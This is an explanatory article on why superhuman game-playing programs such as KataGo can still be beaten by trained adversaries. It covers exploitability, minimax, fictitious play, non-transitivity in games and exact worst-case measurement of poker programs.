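# Superhuman competence and exploitable failures in learned agents

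## The question and the terms needed to answer it

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Go is the best-documented case, but similar failures have turned up in programs for other games and in chatbots. These are all learned systems, meaning software that acquires its behaviour through training instead of hand-written rules. Their failures raise the question of whether a learned system that performs far above human level is also hard to beat when an opponent looks for its weaknesses.

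*Average-case performance* is how well an agent does against the opponents or inputs it normally meets. *Worst-case performance*, or *robustness*, is how well it does against an opponent or input chosen to make it fail. Tournament results and ratings measure average-case performance, and they are the normal basis for calling a program "superhuman". Here, a superhuman program is one that is stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, under stated conditions of search, time and handicap. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, KataGo's creator David Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit research group FAR.AI and co-wrote the attack paper, has settled on "typically superhuman".

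### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the gap between average and worst-case performance is a lasting property of learned systems. Training mainly improves play in the situations it produces, so an attacker who searches deliberately will keep finding losing situations however strong the system becomes. On the other reading, the gap reflects immature training, and the weakness goes away once developers supply the particular experience the system lacks. Wu's explanation of KataGo's defeats is closer to the second reading. In the comments under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimated that the board patterns behind the defeats arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too seldom for training to correct the mistake.

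The readings predict different things about three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the gap is a stable regularity | If the gap is a passing stage |
|---|---|---|
| Systems grow stronger | Attacks stay cheap compared with the cost of training the system | Attacks grow dearer until none costs less than building a better player |
| Developers add defences | Defences stop old attacks, and attackers who adapt find new ones | New attacks become rare and eventually run out |
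| Researchers examine more games | Exploits appear across games and training methods | Exploits cluster where training left a specific gap |

An increase in the computing needed for an attack fits both columns of the first row. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its defences for KataGo forced attackers to use more computing, but the attackers still got through. The ratio of attack computing to training computing is more informative than attack computing alone. If a system takes ten times more computing to train and the attack also takes ten times more, the attacker has kept pace. If the attack comes to need as much computing as training the system, an exploit that takes little computing no longer exists, or at least nobody has found one.

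The second row depends on how researchers test a defence. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the system learns from examples or games that an attack produced. Replaying the old attack is a weak test, since the system has just practised against it. An *adaptive attack*, which the attacker develops or retrains against the defended system, is a much harder test.

As for the third row, Go may be an unusually favorable setting for robustness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs outplay humans by a huge margin, that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that playing well in a zero-sum game does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to beat. Image classifiers do seem to face such a conflict. A failure in Go should then be stronger evidence of a general problem than a failure elsewhere. But Wang and colleagues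 allow that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable, and more Go experiments cannot rule that out.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, estimates how likely robustness is to be solved, meaning that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since smaller losses remain acceptable. The essay gives a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as industrialisation did), 45% that it is solved afterwards, and 35% that it never is. These are subjective estimates about AI in general, but they show that FAR.AI, which helped to produce the best-known attack, thought the problem more likely than not to be solved eventually. The essay cites nearly a decade of work on image classifiers, which had made attacks harder without stopping them,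 as a reason for pessimism. It also finds some reason for hope, because greater capability often brings some robustness and many failures look like plain incompetence, such as KataGo's known trouble with positions that require careful counting.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory gives worst-case performance an exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing such a game, and it may include chance, such as playing rock with 40% probability in rock-paper-scissors. The *best response* to a fixed strategy is the strategy that scores highest against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give a player the same expected payoff,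 called the *value* of the game to that player.

*Exploitability* is what a best response wins beyond that value. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the best response's expected payoff against the strategy, minus the value of the game to the player who makes that response. For a strategy σ:

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of *u*(τ, σ) − *v*

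Here τ ranges over every strategy open to the opponent, *u*(τ, σ) is the opponent's expected payoff from playing τ against σ, and *v* is the value of the game to the opponent. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, the lowest possible value. Conventions vary slightly; for example, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the figure over the two players' seats.

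Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always throws paper beats the rock, ties with the paper and loses to the scissors:

0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × (−1) = 0.10

Always throwing rock against the same player earns 0, and always throwing scissors earns −0.10. Mixing the three throws earns a weighted average of their results, so always throwing paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.10 per game. Someone who throws each option a third of the time wins and loses equally often on average against any opponent, so their exploitability is zero.

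The example also shows how average-case and worst-case rankings can disagree. Against opponents who always throw scissors, the rock-heavy player averages 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 a game and the uniform player averages zero, so a ranking based on these games would put the exploitable player first. Timbers and colleagues similarly note that the uniform strategy only ties on average with an opponent who always throws rock, even though that opponent has an obvious weakness. Equilibrium play protects against loss but is not designed to exploit mistakes.

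Rock-paper-scissors is also the simplest case of *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rating systems such as Elo, which give each player a single number and predict results from the difference, cannot represent such loops. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games like Go and StarCraft contain enormous numbers of these loops at middling levels of skill and far fewer near the top. If so, very strong programs should rarely lose to weak ones, and this is the main theoretical support for the passing-stage reading. That reading does not easily explain why amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, while KataGo beats amateurs.

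Exploitability is a less useful measure in chess or Go. These games involve no hidden information or chance, so a line of play that beats a program once will beat it every time if the program always answers the same way. As Timbers and colleagues note, a strong chess program that loses to one such line and a program that always resigns are both "maximally exploitable". Nobody can compute exact exploitability for Go either, because finding an exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible games, and Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> decision points.

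Researchers train an approximate best response instead. They freeze the program under attack, the *victim*, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and train an *adversary* against it by trial and error. The adversary plays only legal moves but need not play well in general. Its success sets a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well. A failed attack proves much less, since the fault may lie in how the adversary was trained. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess agent at different points in its training and could exploit it after 50,000 training batches but not after 100,000 or more. They attributed the failures to their attack method, which started from random play, never won a game against the later versions, and so had nothing to learn from.

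Almost any Go program can be beaten in principle, so the useful question is how hard it is to beat. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures. *Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the system at a chosen rate. The compute used to train the system itself is a trivial upper bound, because an equally good copy wins half its games. Experiments can only lower this bound, since an attack that needs less compute may always exist. *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the system's results against an adversary improve as it gets more time to search. A system has *human robustness* if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. A program can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, some of the attacks that Tseng and colleagues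 trained took little compute to train and would not fool an amateur, but they quickly become less effective when the victim searches more.

### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. KataGo and the other leading open-source Go programs follow the same basic design.

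At the centre is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The *policy output* gives each possible move a probability. The *value output* estimates the chance of winning. A *tree search* then uses both to look ahead. It begins at the current position and adds continuations one at a time. On the program's own turns, the search steps to the move *c* with the highest score:

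average value of *c* + α × policy(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*))

*N* is the number of positions in the tree from the present one downward, *n*(*c*) is the number from *c* downward, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good results so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability in the policy output and that the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for the program. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the estimate goes into the averages above. After a set number of rounds, the program chooses a move, giving the highest probability to the one it has explored most.

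A program's number of *visits* is the number of positions it examines in this way before a move. More visits make its play stronger. A program with a single visit does no real search and chooses its move directly from the policy output.

A good network lets a program search far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played. But searching less leaves the program more exposed to the network's mistakes. If the value output is wrong about a whole family of positions, the search averages wrong values, and if the policy output gives almost no probability to the move that would save the game, the search seldom reaches it. Enough searching would correct any such mistake, but no computer can search without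 limit.

The network learns by *self-play*, in which the program plays against copies of itself, starting from random moves. Training adjusts the policy output to match the moves that the search favored, and the value output to predict the winner. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove easy exploits, since a copy of the program would find them and the program would learn to counter them. Self-play doesn't remove exploits in positions that neither copy would enter.

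KataGo applied the method with far less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a fiftyfold reduction relative to comparable programs, and KataGo overtook one of them, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo was also a convenient target for attack because its code and networks are public, so anyone can run a frozen copy and play against it as often as their hardware permits.

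### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty intersections next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*.

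An *eye* is an empty point or small area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone placed in either would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot escape capture dead. Most of the exploits in Go target the program's evaluation of whether a group is alive or dead. In the *cyclic attack*, the adversary leads the program to form a ring of stones, which the program wrongly evaluates as safe until the ring can no longer be saved.

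The *ko* rule stops endless recapture by forbidding a move that restores the previous position. A stricter version, superko, forbids a return to any earlier position.

A player may *pass* instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules common in computer Go, each side then counts its stones and the territory it surrounds. White gets a few extra points to compensate for moving second (6.5 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where the half point prevents ties). Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer scoring is automatic and leaves many such stones in place, so a program that passes too early can lose a game that two humans would have scored as its win. A weaker player may also receive a *handicap* of extra stones on the board at the start.

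### Three tests for a claimed exploit

People describe many different events as a human or a simple program "beating the AI". The answers to three questions determine which of these events are relevant to robustness.

An exploitable failure is surprising only if the system was superhuman at the settings used. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people could beat trained fighting-game agents fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks, but this result would matter here only if those agents also beat the best human players. Playing strength can depend heavily on settings. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, ranks among the world's top 500 players at 8 visits, and surpasses every human beyond about 128. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player;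 a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The estimate links KataGo to ELF OpenGo through a chain of programs. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The estimate also assumes that Elo differences carry over from one opponent to the next. The exploit violates that assumption, but the estimate still holds for ordinary play, and "superhuman" here refers only to ordinary play.

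An exploit can be much harder to find than to use. The adversary that beats KataGo took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that this is a significant budget, and that anyone who could query a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times might find a way to beat him at chess too. The objection is fair with regard to finding the exploit. No one can hold a human grandmaster's play fixed and run the experiment, so the human baseline is unknown. Using the strategy seems much easier. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes it as simple and understandable to humans, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says an amateur can copy it. However, the team member who first did so was a Go expert, so his wins alone do not establish how little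 skill it takes.

*Does the strategy lose to weaker players?* A better Go program than KataGo, trained at a tenth of the cost, would pass the other two tests, but its wins would reveal no particular flaw in KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Their third player was one of the authors, a novice, whose wins appear on the project's *Human games* page. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. In all these games, the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's, so it might have done somewhat better with an accurate model of its opponents.

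This last test applies to a strategy, not to the player using it. A strong human who uses the cyclic attack can still beat weaker players at ordinary Go, so for human wins the useful comparison is how the same person does against the program when using the attack and when not using it.

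## What game theory predicts about strong but beatable agents

In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, at least one strategy is impossible to exploit. This follows from the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928. Suppose that one player must announce a strategy before the opponent picks a reply. The strategy may be a random mixture, in which case the player announces the probabilities but not the moves they will produce. The announcer should choose the strategy with the best worst case, and then earns

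max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*)

where *p* is the announcer's strategy, *q* is the opponent's, and *u* is the payoff to the announcer. If the opponent has to announce first instead, the same player earns min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*). Knowing the opponent's strategy cannot hurt, so announcing second is never worse than announcing first. Von Neumann proved that it is never better either, as long as both players may mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who had to announce a single throw would always lose, but a player who announces an even mixture of the three throws loses nothing on average.

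An adversary's trainers have an advantage because they can develop its strategy after the victim is frozen, running the victim as often as they like. This advantage doesn't help against an equilibrium strategy. The theorem covers Go, which is finite if the rules forbid repeated positions. Go also has no hidden information, so optimal play doesn't require randomness. With a half-point in the scoring to prevent ties, one colour can force a win against any opponent.

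But the theorem gives no practical way to find such a strategy in a large game. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10<sup>567</sup> deterministic strategies that behave differently from one another, according to Czarnecki and colleagues.

### Why self-play need not find the equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play trains each new agent to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every agent beats its predecessor, but the sequence makes no progress. In George Brown's *fictitious play*, from 1951, each player instead chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes. Julia Robinson soon proved that in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to equilibrium.

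The guarantee applies to the average of a player's strategies over time, not to the strategy at any given moment. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a run of rock-paper-scissors in which the players repeat one throw 3*q* + 5 times in cycle *q*, the next throw 3*q* + 6 times and the last 3*q* + 7 times. By cycle 100, each throw is repeated more than 300 times in a row. The average gets ever closer to an even mixture of the three throws, but a player fixed at its current strategy would always make the same throw and lose every round to an opponent who knew which one.

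Fictitious play can also converge extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium, measured as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, shrinks at least as fast as *t*<sup>−1/2</sup> after *t* rounds. Yuanhao Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a game of ten options per player in which the distance shrinks only as *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 options in which the distance shrinks as *t*<sup>−1/k</sup>. With 76 options, *k* is 8, and a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, and nothing suggests that Go resembles them, but the results show that a proof of convergence does not guarantee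 that fictitious play gets close to equilibrium in a reasonable time.

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, most games of interest unfold over a sequence of moves. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver extended fictitious play to these games. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) credits them with proving that their exact version converges in two-player zero-sum games. They also proposed an approximate version for larger games, *fictitious self-play*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that it replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning and the exact average with supervised learning. Convergence is still possible with approximation, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that the strategies must approach true best responses in the limit.

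AlphaZero-style training does not meet this condition. Each step makes the network only somewhat better at the positions its own games reach. A true best response would take account of every line of play, including lines that no sensible player would enter. If one of these lines forced a win, the best response would use it, the line would become part of the average, and later strategies would have to counter it. A slightly improved copy of the same network has the same weaknesses and seldom reaches the positions that expose them.

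Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has a deterministic optimal strategy, so a single network could in principle be unexploitable without any averaging if it chose correctly in every position an opponent could bring about. The gap in coverage is therefore probably more important in Go than the lack of averaging. Cycles do still occur during training. *SAI* (2019), which describes a Go program of that name, reports "rock-paper-scissors" triples among the successive networks that such projects produce.

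### A high rating does not bound exploitability

An agent might make a losing mistake only in positions that arise in 1 of 10,000 ordinary games. Even if it loses all of those games, its win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. For an agent that wins half its games, this is a loss of about 0.07 Elo points. Testers would need roughly 100 million games before a drop of that size exceeded two standard errors.

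Now suppose an opponent can steer the agent into such a position in 90% of games. That opponent wins about 90% of the time, even if it loses all the other games. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the game value is 0, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, out of a possible 1. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes play against ordinary opponents and doesn't limit what a deliberate opponent can do.

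This example depends mainly on the assumption about steering. A trap is harmless if it works only after the agent plays five moves it would never choose. The dangerous positions are those the agent enters on its own because it misjudges them, as KataGo does when it allows the cyclic attack.

Self-play gives such a mistake very little weight. A million training games would contain about 100 examples, and some of these would reinforce the mistake. The same network plays both sides, so if it wrongly evaluates one side's stones as safe, it probably does the same when playing the other side and may never try to capture them. The endangered side can then go on to win, which seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation. A change to the network that removed the mistake but lowered the win rate by 0.02 percentage points elsewhere would also lower the average win rate, so training that maximises this average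 would favour keeping the mistake. In games against the steering opponent, the same mistake comes up 9,000 times as often, so those games provide a strong signal about it.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that Elo scores are also highly sensitive to who is in the tournament pool. The imaginary agent would keep its high rating against ordinary players but lose it in a pool full of opponents who knew the trap.

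### Games with no best player

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives a general account of when self-play works. It treats the trained agents as the strategies and writes φ(*v*, *w*) for the advantage of agent *v* over agent *w*. It proves that any symmetric zero-sum game between such agents is the sum of two parts. In the *transitive* part, every agent has a rating *f*, and the advantage is the difference *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). In the *cyclic* part, each agent's advantages over all the others average out to zero, so a gain against some opponents always comes with a loss against others. Self-play relies on the transitive part because it assumes that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones.

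Their *disc game* shows what happens when that assumption fails completely. Each agent is a point in a disc around the origin, with coordinates (*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>), and

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>

A point on the disc beats every point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Self-play must therefore move clockwise to beat the current agent, and it can circle the disc forever, with each new agent beating the last. The point at the centre ties with every other point, so no agent can exploit it. It is also the average of agents spaced evenly around the disc, so a method that responds to averages can succeed where self-play keeps circling.

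Balduzzi and colleagues also ran experiments on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides a budget among several areas (here, ten coins among three areas). The final agent from self-play did worse than the groups of agents that three other training methods produced. Self-play slightly outperformed two of those methods when the researchers counted every agent it had generated during training.

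Real games mix the two parts, and Go programs showed cycles before anyone trained an adversary against them. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) found one among two reduced versions of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, and the commercial program Zen. One version used AlphaGo's value network and the other its policy network. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) compared the results with the Elo predictions:

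| Match | Observed win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. However, the strongest version of AlphaGo beat Zen and every other version of AlphaGo. The cycle appeared only among weaker programs, as we would expect if cycles fade as skill increases.

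### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues predict that the strategies in games people enjoy playing form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of non-transitivity. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the equilibrium.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves only that enormous cycles of strategies exist. In the proof for Go, each player places stones on one half of the board to encode an identifying number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a fixed table and produce the result it prescribes, for instance by resigning. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle, and the half-board can encode at least 2<sup>1000</sup> different numbers. These strategies are useless for ordinary play, so they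 belong in the wide middle of the spinning top. The narrowing above them is a hypothesis, which the paper tests by sampling.

For most games they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead, and played them against each other. They measured non-transitivity by *Nash clustering*, which finds an equilibrium of the sampled agents, sets aside the agents that equilibrium includes as one cluster, and repeats with the rest. Larger clusters indicate more cycles at that skill level. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top, as predicted. But the Go boards were only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, and all the agents were variants of a few search methods.

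Later studies of human players found the same shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online games and found the most non-transitivity between ratings of 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But in the chess study, a "strategy" is the average result of everyone in a narrow band of ratings, which hides any one player's particular weakness. Where players in two bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts, which is transitive by construction.

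Wang and colleagues read the prediction as implying that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. But on the full-size Go board, their adversary beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the adversary is a kind of low-skill strategy that neither humans nor ordinary training would produce, so it is outside the population the theory describes.

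How well this reply works depends on which version of the hypothesis it defends. In the strict version, strategies form layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. All members of a cycle must then share a layer, so KataGo would share one with the amateurs who beat the adversary. Either KataGo, despite its strength, is nowhere near the top of the spinning top, or Go does not have strict layers. The looser version, based on Nash clusters, requires only that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as those below it. The adversary does not contradict this version, because individual strategies can still lose to weaker ones. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training can find very weak strategies that still beat their target, and they cite cases from StarCraft and Dota 2.

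The choice of population may even create the appearance of a hierarchy. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that groups of similar agents tend to look transitive even when the game is not. A smooth advantage function is approximately linear among nearly identical agents, and a linear advantage function is equivalent to a difference in ratings. Halving the spread of the agents reduces the transitive part of their results (measured as an expected square) to about a quarter of its former size and the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less. The argument fails near some equilibria, where the slope is zero and cycles can persist. It may still explain some of the apparent hierarchy among top Go programs, most of which share one basic design.

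Under this reply, the spinning top still describes ordinary players, but it is no longer useful as an argument for robustness, because a single strategy outside the usual population is enough to make a program highly exploitable. The adversary's poor record against amateurs doesn't make it irrelevant either, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems inferior to all the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

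### Why the trade-off in image classifiers does not carry over

Research on image classifiers gives another reason to think that capability and robustness diverge. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some tasks no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In their example, a classifier must guess a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, from a list of numbers. The first number equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise. Each of the remaining *d* numbers is mostly noise, with a mean of η*y* and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

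With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each noisy number alone barely helps predict the label, but their average predicts it about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06, a small fraction of the noise, can move their mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so that the average predicts the wrong label just as reliably. A classifier that uses only the first number resists this attack but is right only 95% of the time.

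In general, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ is at most 19δ accurate under attack. At 99% ordinary accuracy, it gets at most 19% right under attack. More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself. The noisy numbers help classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change them without changing the correct answer. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also traces the trade-off to correlations that hold in the training data and break elsewhere.

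An opponent in Go cannot misrepresent the position, because the stones on the board are the whole position, and a winning move wins however the position arose. An adversary who creates an unfamiliar pattern also changes the correct evaluation, so a program can evaluate that pattern correctly without losing accuracy in familiar positions. The best strategy against a perfect opponent is also the one that nobody can exploit.

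A conflict can still arise if developers want the best possible results against a particular group of opponents, as with the player who throws mostly rock to profit from people who throw scissors. A network of limited size might also have to give up some ordinary strength to handle rare positions. A larger network might overcome this limitation, whereas no classifier of any size escapes the trade-off in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

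### What theory leaves to experiment

The minimax theorem implies that a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy with no exploitable weakness, but it does not establish that any actual network plays such a strategy. The theorem covers all possible strategies, and a network of a given size can represent only some of them. Every network that developers can build may be beatable by another, so that only a mixture of several networks would hold up against them all.

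Game theory allows an agent that plays imperfectly to have almost any combination of rating and exploitability. A superhuman program may have a weakness that makes it lose nine games in ten, or it may have only weaknesses that no opponent can reach. Researchers have to measure how much effort it takes to find an exploit and to remove it, and whether new weaknesses appear as fast as training removes old ones.

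## Poker programs whose worst-case losses can be measured

Heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em is small enough for researchers to compute exactly how much a program loses to a perfect opponent, instead of training an adversary and hoping it finds the worst weakness. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Limit games fix the bet sizes, while no-limit games let players bet any number of their chips. One player starts with a forced bet called the big blind, and the other with half that amount. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and professionals aim to win at least 50.

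### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a kind of self-play that dates from 2007. CFR separately tracks the *regret* for each action at every *information set*. An information set is a decision as the player sees it, with the player's own cards and the betting so far but not the opponent's cards. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it there instead of following its current strategy.

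Kuhn poker, a game with three cards (jack, queen and king), is small enough to follow by hand. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip, and after a check the opponent has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Suppose the first player holds the jack, so any bet is a bluff, and both players begin by choosing each action half the time.

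1. A bet wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A check averages −1.25, because the jack loses every showdown and the player sometimes calls a bet as well. The half-and-half strategy averages −0.875.
2. The regret for betting is −0.5 − (−0.875) = 0.375, and the regret for checking is −1.25 − (−0.875) = −0.375.
3. The player now chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets and treats negative totals as zero. Only betting has a positive total, so the player always bluffs in round two.
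4. The opponent has updated its strategy too, and now calls every bet with a queen or king. A bluff loses 2 chips, while checking and then folding would have lost 1. The round adds 0 to the regret for betting and 1 to the regret for checking.
5. The totals are now 0.375 and 0.625, so the player bluffs 37.5% of the time in round three.

Over many rounds, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium, in which the jack bluffs at most a third of the time.

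CFR also weights the regret at each decision by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to it. In the example, this probability is always one in three, so it cancels out. The player's own choices do not affect the weight, so a situation that the player usually avoids still counts in full. AlphaZero-style programs, by contrast, learn mainly from positions that their own games reach.

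### Abstraction and the holes it leaves

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and the usual no-limit version has more than 10<sup>160</sup>. For years, developers could not run CFR on either, so they solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that resembles the real one, and used its solution to play the real game.

Card abstraction groups similar hands into buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this on a shortened form of hold'em with 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence after the first three shared cards. In the larger of two versions of that game, a strategy with 200 buckets was exploitable for 284 mbb/g, and one with 30,000 buckets was exploitable for 41 mbb/g.

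Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes and translates any other bet into one of them. If a program treats a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet, it calls too often. Calling a pot-sized bet breaks even with a one-in-three chance of winning, but calling a bet of twice the pot requires a two-in-five chance. An opponent who knows the program's bet sizes can choose the bets it translates worst.

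An abstraction can estimate the value of a game well and still produce a poor strategy. Brown and Sandholm found that the second player wins about 37 mbb/g in their shortened game if both sides play perfectly. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game gave an estimate of 35, but its strategy for the first player lost 112 to a best response.

### Exact measurements in limit hold'em

A direct best-response calculation for limit hold'em would have to visit 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a much faster method. It follows only the public events (bets and face-up cards) and evaluates all the private hands together at each point. It also merges situations that differ only in the names of the suits, and divides the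 work into 24,570 independent pieces. The calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

The team could then compare exploitability with tournament results. In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the program Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by 3 mbb/g, but Rockhopper was exploitable for 300 mbb/g and Hyperborean for only 135. Another entrant, PULPO, won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field, although it was exploitable for 399 mbb/g. Its developers had accepted more exploitability in return for larger wins against weak opponents.

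As CFR ran on a fixed abstraction, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even while the strategy kept improving in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. It matters for the two readings of the capability gap because larger abstractions, which model the game in more detail, generally reduced exploitability, while longer training eventually made it slightly worse.

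### How Cepheus essentially solved the limit game

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that does not use abstraction. Cepheus uses CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can be chosen again as soon as it becomes useful. In the Kuhn example, checking would start round two at 0 instead of −0.375, and the player would bluff 27% of the time in round three. CFR+ also updates the whole game tree in every round. The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and used nearly 11 terabytes of disk space.

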